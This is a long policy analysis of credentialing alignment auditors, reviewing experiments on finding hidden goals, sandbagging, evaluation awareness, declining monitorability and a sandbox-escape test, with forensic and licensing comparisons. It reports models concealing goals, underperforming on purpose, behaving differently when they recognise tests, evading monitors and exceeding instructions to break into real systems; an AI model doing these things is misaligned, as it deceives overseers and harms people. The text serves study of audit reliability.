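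The levels mostly measure how far an auditor has to trust the company, but an alignment auditor also has to worry about deception by the model. An AAL-3 conclusion is supposed to be very likely true, but its requirements concern time, access and monitoring, not how often a test misses a hidden goal. A team could have full access for years and still rely on a poor test. Regulators could fix this by requiring auditors to report a measured error rate alongside the level, or to state that nobody has measured one.

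Credentials can also be temporary or conditional. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and drops to a lower status when those conditions change materially. For individual evaluators, Kalkar and colleagues suggest periodic recertification, citing a privacy qualification that holders must renew every two years. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. A regulator could also make a first credential provisional, limiting it to certain kinds of audit until there is evidence about the holder's methods.

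A revocable credential lasts until someone takes it away, so an obsolete method can stay approved because nobody acts, and delay benefits its supporters. If approval expires after two years instead, a method's supporters have to make the case for it again. This reverses the position at ISO, where a minority can block a revision.

The accreditor would decide whether to renew a certificate when a set date arrives, the model changes or a better method becomes available. It would first need to define which changes to a model are material, and Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on this. If the definition includes minor changes, auditors will spend their time on renewals, and if it leaves out major ones, certificates will stay valid after they no longer describe the system. The shortage of auditors could also turn renewal into a formality.

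### A label that people misread

A developer could advertise an audit by a "state-recognised auditor", and few customers would realise that the state had checked only the auditor's finances, security and honesty. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A conduct credential might have that effect if companies used it to suggest that their models were safe.

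Supporters can reply that the regulator controls the label. It could call the scheme a register, require a plain disclaimer and forbid developers from citing the credential as evidence about a model. Kalkar and colleagues would also attach to each evaluation a public statement of its scope, result and limitations. These measures help people who read the statement more than people who only see an advertisement. But without a scheme, developers can advertise an "independent audit" by someone who owns their shares.

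### A temporary scheme that stays

The compromise could also reduce the pressure to set method standards. Politicians could claim to have regulated auditors, developers would have an easy way to comply, and auditors with conduct credentials would have little reason to ask for a harder test. In the calculation above, conduct rules cut the yearly loss from 1 unit to 0.6. If the scheme lengthened the wait for method standards from three years to five, the total loss would be 5 × 0.6 = 3 units, the same as waiting three years with no scheme. Any further delay would make the compromise worse than having no interim scheme.

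The usual remedy is to write an expiry date into the law, so that the scheme ends unless legislators renew it after reviewing the evidence on methods. Legislators often renew schemes without much thought, so someone also has to produce that evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the companies' fund for proficiency tests and shared methods. Requiring auditors to disclose that a method is untested could also help, since clients may start to ask why it is still untested after several years. But if every auditor makes the same disclosure, clients may get used to it.

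### A board that serves the firms it oversees

The people who know enough to oversee alignment auditors mostly work for auditors or developers. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes close ties of staff and funding among the forum's twelve members, the AI industry and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put much money into AI safety. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Brundage, whose paper with colleagues proposes an oversight body for auditors, works for another of the forum's founding members. These ties don't mean that the members' evaluations are dishonest, but an oversight board drawn from the same group would be judging organizations to which it has close ties.

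Developers are writing guidance too. OpenAI has published recommendations for outside evaluations that it hopes will inform emerging standards, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has issued a report on how its member firms use such assessments. Manheim and colleagues accept that a standards board would not by itself prevent capture, but they expect that if the board worked openly, everyone could at least see whether it was making progress.

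Dividing power would help more. Kalkar and colleagues would bar the body that approves IVOs from doing evaluations, and keep both IVOs and developers out of the governance of the fund that pays for them. They also cite concern about a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers' staff share the same social circles and ideas about risk, which a ban on owning shares would not address. In its letter, the forum asks companies to bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements, which would partly address the problem.

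Capture is a stronger objection to certifying methods than to regulating conduct. If a board set too low a pass mark for a test of hidden goals, only a few specialists would notice, and many of them might have helped to set it. But a journalist could easily explain the problem if the board let auditors take jobs with their clients. For example, Bak-Coleman published detailed criticisms of AEF-1 within a week of writing about the forum's funding, without first settling which audit method works best.

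## How well current alignment audit methods work

To measure how well an audit method works, researchers plant a goal or a bad habit in a model and have auditors look for it without telling them what it is. In experiments so far, auditors' results have ranged from very good to worse than guessing. The results depended heavily on how researchers planted the fault and what the auditors had access to.

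### Looking for one planted goal

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. The researchers invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that these programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on made-up documents about the flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Further training taught it not to admit this.

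Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights (the numbers that make up the network) and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it failed. Many outside auditors today have roughly the same access as the fourth team.

All four teams examined the same model, and the difference in access explains the one failure at least as well as bad luck does. These results therefore don't show that alignment audits succeed 75% of the time. The successful teams could also search training data that included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. If a model developed a goal by accident, its training data would probably not contain such documents.

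People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent that remembers nothing from earlier attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the goal in 13% of single investigations, and that pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. The human teams with full access did better. A human reader also beat the automated auditor in the later saboteur experiment by Treutlein and colleagues.

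### Fifty-six planted models

An auditor who finds one planted goal may still miss others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 14 behaviours each planted in four ways to make 56 models. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a model had behaved that way.

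At first, many of the models confessed when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a deceptive model. The researchers therefore trained all 56 not to confess. They trained some only on examples of good concealment, and trained others on those examples while also penalising confessions. This combination worked better.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right. The agent made 16 attempts with each combination of model and tool.

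| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The model continues a plain text; a second AI model supplies varied openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message; a second AI model supplies varied prompts | 53.2% |
| The agent dictates the first words of the reply; a second AI model supplies varied versions | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques above without the second AI model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
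| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated audit tool | 30.9% |
| A change to the network's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Success rates behind these averages varied widely between models. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. Based on its overall average, it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training in concealment, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A certifier that tested only the easiest group could approve a tool that adds little to ordinary chat on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group better resembles a future frontier model,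 and recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

Tools that examine the network's internal activity helped less than the human teams' success might suggest. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training in concealment. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity down into features that people can often name. It rarely helped, but in one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation it raised the agent's successes from one run in 16 to eight in 16. A certificate would have to record such exceptions, because a tool's usefulness could depend heavily on the kind of fault.

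Agents that read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with ordinary chat alone. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, against 60 without Petri. They questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and weren't meant to cover every possible fault, so a better-prepared audit might have done well. Still, an auditor who reads a summary first may stop looking for faults it doesn't mention.

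Agents also misread good evidence. When one model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the change directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. Agents also left tools unused. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue a plain text, they never tried it. It therefore makes little sense to certify a tool separately from the auditor who uses it.

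Even the best results came from a test that was in some ways easier than a real audit. The agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. It also had ten guesses. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the results give an estimate of sensitivity but no false-alarm rate. The models were also old and, at 70 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, so faults might be harder to find in newer ones. On the other hand, the agent itself ran on a small model that is now a year old, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the same tools.

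### False alarms and deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers at AISI and two other organisations, studied models that hide what they can do, a behaviour called sandbagging. The auditors lost in its experiment, which was designed to penalise false alarms. Developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing its dangerous abilities, so a model that failed these tests on purpose could be released with too few safeguards.

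A red team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they scored below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let a referee confirm the sandbagging. The other three did not. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was, and it needed evidence that the referee could follow.

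In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three sound models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

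The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate mistakes looked like real ones. The probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly pointed to one sandbagger on many tasks, but the odd habits of the red team's models also triggered them. The blue team found the probe results hard to interpret and didn't know how far to trust them. In an easier practice round, where the red team had made little effort, reading transcripts and varying prompts had mostly worked, although one sandbagger went undetected there too.

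The researchers had more success when they trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored its full performance every time. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. A developer could still use the training to remove any hidden underperformance without knowing whether there was any. It would be much easier for an auditor to confirm that the developer had done the training than to confirm that a model was honest.

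The experiment involved only ten models, including those in the practice round, and one blue team. Taylor and colleagues accept that this is too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. The number of models a certifier would need depends on the standard of proof. But the result does show that a capable team with six weeks' worth of working hours could get most of its judgments wrong. An accreditor that had examined only the team's qualifications and record-keeping might well have approved it.

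### Planted faults and natural ones

All these success rates are for planted faults. There are good reasons to think natural faults could be harder to find, and some reasons to think they could be easier.

Narrow training changes a small part of a network in ways that researchers can often interpret, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge about their own models. A fault that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely and leave fewer traces. Researchers also plant behaviours that they have thought of and can describe in a sentence, because otherwise they couldn't mark the auditor's answers. A natural fault may not fit any category on the auditor's list. A model with its own reasons for deceiving people might also adapt to whatever the auditor tried, unlike a model trained to underperform deliberately, which follows a fixed policy.

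But the red team in the sandbagging experiment was trying to beat the auditors. It trained the models directly to deceive, so they didn't need to plan the deception in their written reasoning. A model that came to sandbag by accident might work out its strategy in writing, where an auditor could read it. Natural faults could therefore be either easier or harder to catch than planted ones, and a certifier can't correct for the difference by simply lowering the auditors' scores.

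Some natural failures are now available for comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in 2026, the model went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, with its cyber safeguards off. In other tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet, and they broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

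Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, which is evidence that its audits can detect natural misalignment. It is weaker evidence that they can detect hidden goals, because the models hid these tendencies poorly, if at all. Identifying a tendency also doesn't show how much damage a model will do when it unexpectedly has a live internet connection.

The search for such incidents was also an unplanned test of the search method. Anthropic first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR in August, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent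 cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is fairly weak evidence that the search works, because the company already knew about them when it designed the search. The number of similar incidents that both searches missed is unknown. The fourth incident was discovered because an outside reviewer needed the files, which is a practical argument for outside review even when the reviewer's methods are no better than the developer's.

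UK AISI has tried to measure more directly how well a detector works on natural failures. It built a monitor for cheating in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and compared its results with examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. People probably find the more obvious examples, so a monitor could catch most of those and still miss subtler cheating. But this approach gives an error rate on behaviour that nobody planted, which the experiments with planted models can't do.

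### Models that notice the test

Alignment auditors also have to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that when evaluators gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a political sycophancy test that they considered somewhat clumsy, the model replied "I think you're testing me" and asked them to be honest about it. Auditors can see the problem when a model voices its suspicion, but if the model says nothing and behaves better than usual, the result will be wrong without any visible sign.

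A little arithmetic shows how far wrong. If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, misbehaves at a rate *p* when it thinks a situation is real, and misbehaves at a rate *q* when it recognises a test, the auditor will observe

(1 − a) × p + a × q

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that the model recognised the test in 43% of transcripts. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognised only those tests, its true rate of misbehaviour would be 1.75 times the observed rate, which is too small an error to change most conclusions. But if it recognised 99% of the tests, mostly without showing it, the true rate would be 100 times the observed one, so an observed rate of one in 10,000 would mean a true rate of one in 100. Auditors have no good way to count the tests a model recognises without showing it.

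Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the incidents caused by the misconfiguration, the test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes this may take risks it would avoid on a real network, so *q* can be higher than *p*. The audit would then overstate how badly the model behaves in ordinary use. It could also reveal a real danger, because a model in ordinary use may wrongly conclude that it is in a test.

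A model's behaviour in a test can depend on who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported on Transluce's blog that several frontier models behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher or works for certain AI organisations. The models may express less confidence about their own behaviour, show less suspicion of potentially harmful requests, or reason more often. Users don't have to identify themselves for this to happen, because some coding tools put the user's email address into the model's context, and models can recognise some authors from their writing style alone.

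The newsletter *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (2026) describes a study of 280 identities, four tasks and 24 models. The effects were small but statistically significant, and often appeared even when the model didn't mention recognising anyone. They also varied between models and between individuals, so an auditor couldn't correct for them with one standard adjustment. Auditors could use invented identities and vary them. This is worth doing before any accreditation scheme publishes a list of approved auditors, since future models could learn the names on it.

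Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to check for evaluation awareness, but this method is becoming less reliable. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could all get worse as models improve. The institute then tracked the warning signs in its own tests of new models. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

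Researchers have found that models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so an auditor who reads the reasoning sees less of the work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

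In another test, the institute told models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The 45% figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try, and the model was tested with its safeguards off. The test therefore measures what the model can do on request and doesn't estimate how often it would try to escape without being told to.

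AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a central safeguard, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. These results also make older measurements of audit methods less reliable. An auditor who found planted faults in 2025 partly by reading a model's reasoning may find fewer in a 2026 model that needs to write down less of its reasoning.

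### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A reviewer judging a real frontier model must combine all this uncertain evidence into one conclusion. METR did so in October 2026, when it reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August risk report. The whole report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues its case on misalignment through eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which the company hasn't noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the second with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment of those models. It judges that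 each of these alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it very unlikely.

Four modest arguments can together make a strong one only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests could weaken the evidence from both the alignment assessment and Anthropic's experience with earlier models, because earlier audits used similar tests. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

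For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in March, on Claude Opus 4.6, it had received material beyond the report itself.

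The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

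*Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes "inability arguments", which rest on a model's limited capability, as the simplest kind of safety argument. If a catastrophe would require a long, undetected attack that the model can't carry out, the model's goals matter much less. Evaluators can test whether it has the necessary abilities by giving it difficult tasks. To argue that a capable model wouldn't attempt the attack, they would need a method that works even when the model is trying to deceive them. The experiments with planted faults don't provide one that a reviewer could rely on.

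An inability argument gets weaker as models improve, and METR itself estimates that the length of tasks they can do doubles in less than four months. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research are already saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer show how much more they can do. A conclusion that was reasonable in October may need new evidence within months, even if the models' alignment has not changed.

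The argument also depends on models not hiding their abilities. In the sandbagging experiment, the blue team couldn't reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose. Training on a correct answer did remove the underperformance, so developers have a partial remedy. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that hold back for reasons of their own, and that their tests had clear right answers, unlike much of the work that makes a model dangerous.

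The METR review doesn't validate any method for judging alignment, because its conclusion didn't rest mainly on one. There is no evidence that the reviewers did their work badly. They disclosed their access and the company's veto, and said that the evidence supported only limited conclusions.

### Methods with a measured record, and those without

The methods can now be sorted by how well anyone has measured them.

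| Evidence | Method | Best result so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | AI agents that question a model | 35.5% success with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, across 56 planted models | No sound models, so no false-alarm rate; small, old models |
| Measured | Tools for examining internal activity, used by an AI agent | Small gains on easier models and small losses on harder ones | Results depend heavily on how researchers planted the fault |
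| Partial | Teams with a model's weights and training data | Three out of three found the goal | Only one planted model |
| Partial | A person reading the worst transcripts from an automated audit | Five out of five models classified correctly | One reader and overt sabotage |
| Partial | Detection of sandbagging | Two out of five models classified correctly | One blue team; many false alarms |
| Partial | Removal of sandbagging by training on a correct answer | Worked on every sandbagger in the experiment | Planted sandbaggers from one base model |
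| Partial | Searches of logs for incidents | Four out of four known incidents found again | Nobody knows how many it missed |
| None | Detection of a concealed goal that arose naturally in a frontier model | No measured success rate | No agreed set of natural cases to test on |
| None | Correction for tests that a model recognises silently | No measured accuracy | Auditors can't observe the silent cases |
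| None | Overall judgments of misalignment risk | No measured accuracy | Catastrophes are, fortunately, too rare to check predictions against |

Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the agents in the first row missed the planted behaviour in at least four runs out of ten. But because this failure rate has been measured, a certifier could state it, repeat the test on a new version of the agent, and require a higher score next time. For the methods with partial evidence, a certifier would be basing the pass mark on results from one team or one model. That might be right for log searches, where a failure can be traced and the method improved, and wrong for sandbagging tests, where the auditors accused every sound model of underperforming on purpose in the first phase.

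Most people would expect an "accredited alignment auditor" to have mastered what is in the last rows. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also thinks it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect good behaviour or training that taught the models to game the benchmarks. She considers companies' safety claims still too imprecise to verify, so she thinks outside evaluators should spend their time producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators by their work, without relying on a certificate.

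## What credentials have done to quality and methods in other fields

Other fields have issued credentials before anyone had measured how well their methods worked. American crime laboratories gained accreditation while their examiners still relied on unproven comparisons of hairs and bite marks. States licensed midwives and doctors before most of modern medicine existed, and the licences probably saved lives. New York City required audits of hiring software and specified the calculation auditors had to perform, but it didn't test the auditors, and many of the audits reveal very little. Credentials seem to have raised quality where they enforced precautions already known to work, and to have done much less where nobody knew how often the approved method was wrong.

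### Accredited laboratories and unproven methods

A professional body began accrediting American crime laboratories in 1982. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 70% of publicly funded laboratories were accredited in 2002 and 88% in 2014. Inspectors looked at how a laboratory stored evidence, trained staff, kept records and corrected mistakes. Other bodies certified individual examiners. Neither accreditation nor certification required anyone to measure how often hair or bite-mark comparisons implicated the wrong person.

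The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), which Congress requested, concluded that no method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. It still called for mandatory accreditation and certification, alongside research on accuracy and a new federal agency for forensic science, so supporters of early accreditation can fairly cite it. But Congress never created the agency. A federal subcommittee took up the recommendations, and the White House's *Strengthening the Forensic Sciences* (2014) has chapters on certification, proficiency tests and a code of ethics, which are easier to produce than evidence of accuracy.

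Experts may make erroneous claims when nobody has measured their errors, as a review of the FBI's hair comparisons shows. Examiners compared hairs under a microscope and testified about whether a hair from a crime scene could be the defendant's. The FBI and two defence organisations set out to re-examine nearly 3,000 cases, Wisconsin Watch (2017) reported. By April 2015 the review had found erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials in which prosecutors had used such testimony against the defendant, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. At least 35 of those defendants had been sentenced to death, and 33 of their cases contained errors. The errors came from 26 of the 28 examiners, according to *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a statement from the national association of defence lawyers (NACDL).

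Some FBI examiners implied that a hair could have come from nobody else. Others gave a probability, but the ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000* explains that research had not established how often different people's hairs look alike under a microscope. Erroneous testimony doesn't prove that the defendant was innocent, or even that the hair was someone else's. But in 2002 Max Houck and Bruce Budowle compared 80 microscopic matches with DNA results and found that nine, about 11%, were between hairs from different people.

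The hair cases are only weak evidence about accreditation, because most of the testimony dates from before the FBI laboratory was accredited in 1998. The laboratory was already accredited when it made its best-known fingerprint mistake in 2004. Three of its examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, and an independent, court-appointed expert agreed with them. Spanish police then matched the print to another man.

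### Foundational validity

The Mayfield case led the FBI to support a direct test of fingerprint examiners. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues published the results in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), a century after American courts began accepting fingerprint evidence. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each and compared their answers with the correct ones. The examiners wrongly matched about 0.1% of the pairs that came from different people and missed 7.5% of the true matches. Five examiners made all the false matches, and no other examiner who saw the same pair repeated the error.

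In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House, turned this kind of test into a general requirement. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, it called a method "foundationally valid" if empirical studies had shown three things:

- The same examiner gets the same result again from the same evidence.
- Different examiners get the same result.
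- The results are accurate, with error rates that researchers have measured and that are acceptable for the intended use.

For methods that depend on human judgement, the council wanted more than one research group to run "black-box" studies, in which many examiners work on cases with known answers and researchers count the mistakes. It used a separate term, "validity as applied", for whether a particular examiner can carry out the method and did so in the case at hand. Certification and proficiency tests can help with that. But the council insisted that neither experience nor good professional practice, including accreditation and certification, could substitute for evidence of foundational validity.

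| Method | The council's conclusion in 2016 | Errors in the main studies |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid | Chance matches are extremely rare; laboratory mistakes are a bigger risk |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with more errors than many jurors would expect | About 1 false match in 604 comparisons in one study and 1 in 24 in another |
| Firearms | Not yet shown to be valid | About 1 false match in 66, in the only suitably designed study |
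| Hair under a microscope | Not shown to be valid | 9 of 80 reported matches were wrong |
| Bite marks | Far from valid, with poor prospects | Examiners could not reliably agree on whether a mark was a human bite |

The fingerprint and firearms figures cover only comparisons in which the prints or cartridge cases (the spent casings that a gun ejects) came from different sources and the examiners reached a conclusion. The council also wanted courts to hear how high the true false-match rate could plausibly be. Ulery and colleagues' results implied 1 false match in 604, but they had so few errors to count that the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 306. The equivalent upper limit for the other fingerprint study was 1 in 18.

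John Butler, a forensic scientist at the US standards institute NIST, put the central question to Physics Today (2016) as "Do you have data to support your claims?" The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Barack Obama to object to the logic of the council's report, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations. The department had suggested that the council might have overlooked relevant studies, but when the council asked for them, the department concluded that it had none to add, according to the council's addendum (PCAST, 2017). A better objection to a single error rate is that the rate depends on how difficult the test cases are, which may partly explain the large gap between the two fingerprint studies.

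Practice has changed since then, though slowly. The Justice Department now forbids its examiners to claim that a match rules out everyone else or that their method never fails. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have testified, without any caveat, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. In 2025 Hicklin and colleagues reported a new test of fingerprint examiners, this time using pairs of prints from searches of a large database. The false-match rate was about 0.2%, and one participant made most of the false matches.

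Accreditation probably put little pressure on forensic methods because accreditors demand less evidence for established techniques. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate methods it has developed itself, but for a standard method the laboratory mainly has to show that it can carry out the procedure properly. Every laboratory can therefore assume that somebody else has proved the standard method works. An accreditor of alignment auditors could repeat this mistake by adopting one automated audit as the standard and then checking only that firms run it correctly.

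The fingerprint studies are also encouraging, because researchers measured examiners' accuracy without first agreeing on a theory of how examiners recognise a match. Alignment researchers can likewise count how often auditors find planted goals before settling what it means for a model to have a goal.

An error rate for alignment audits could be wrong from the start, because an AI model may recognise an audit and behave better during it, whereas a fingerprint looks the same whether or not someone is examining it. The rate would also go out of date much sooner than one for fingerprint examination. A model's successor may behave differently within months, while prints collected in 2011 still resemble those from crime scenes today. Forensic researchers worry mainly about the examiners, who may take more care when they know they are being tested, so Houston's crime laboratory hides test cases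 in ordinary work. An equally realistic trial of alignment auditors would have to hide the test from both the auditor and the model.

### Licences for midwives and doctors

The best historical evidence for early credentials comes from American health care. Midwives attended around half of American births in 1900. Over the next four decades, states and cities began to license them at different times, so economists can compare changes in deaths where a law took effect with changes elsewhere. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison and found that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 6 to 7%. At 700 deaths per 100,000 births, close to the American rate in the 1920s, that would be 42 to 49 fewer deaths.

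Medical knowledge was immature at the time. Doctors had no antibiotics and could do little about many complications, but they knew that clean hands and instruments helped to prevent childbed fever, a leading cause of maternal death. A licensing board could require midwives to keep both clean. Some authorities also trained and inspected midwives, so part of the benefit may have come from teaching them rather than from excluding the worst.

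In *Specialization and Regulation* (2005), Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim examined whether early licensing laws for doctors and ten other occupations mainly protected customers who couldn't judge quality or mainly protected professionals from competition. For doctors, they looked at entry into the profession, earnings, death rates and malpractice. They concluded that the evidence from the period fitted customer protection better. Their case is less direct than the midwifery study's because it combines several kinds of evidence, but it supports the same conclusion.

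Doctors in this period also disagreed about the basics, much as alignment researchers do. Homeopaths and eclectics, who relied largely on plant remedies, competed with regular physicians. In 1890, New York responded by setting up a separate examining board for each of the three schools. Candidates answered common questions on subjects such as anatomy, while each board set its own questions on treatment. This let the state test shared knowledge without deciding whose remedies worked, but it also meant licensing doctors who used ineffective treatments.

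Medicine changed enormously after states began licensing doctors, so licensing doesn't have to freeze a profession's methods. One likely reason is that states licensed doctors without dictating their treatments, so doctors could adopt new drugs. This supports credentials for individual alignment auditors more than it supports approving a particular test for hidden goals.

### Evidence against licensing

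Studies of more recent licensing are much less favourable. The economist Morris Kleiner reviewed the evidence in *Licensing Occupations* (2006) and found little sign that licensing improves service quality overall, though it often raises prices. In one of the studies, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of 464 Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter or looser rules for dentists. Recruits from the stricter states didn't have healthier teeth, but basic dental care cost more there. A 2015 White House review, which drew on Kleiner's work, found that only two of twelve studies linked stricter licensing to better quality.

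Relaxing the rules can also be harmless. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that when states let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision, the price of a child's routine check-up fell by 3 to 16%, with no detectable change in infant deaths. Accounting is a closer comparison to alignment auditing. Many US states raised the education required of new accountants to 150 credit hours, which adds roughly a fifth year of university. John Barrios found in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022) that the change reduced the number of entrants by about 15% without a measurable gain in quality.

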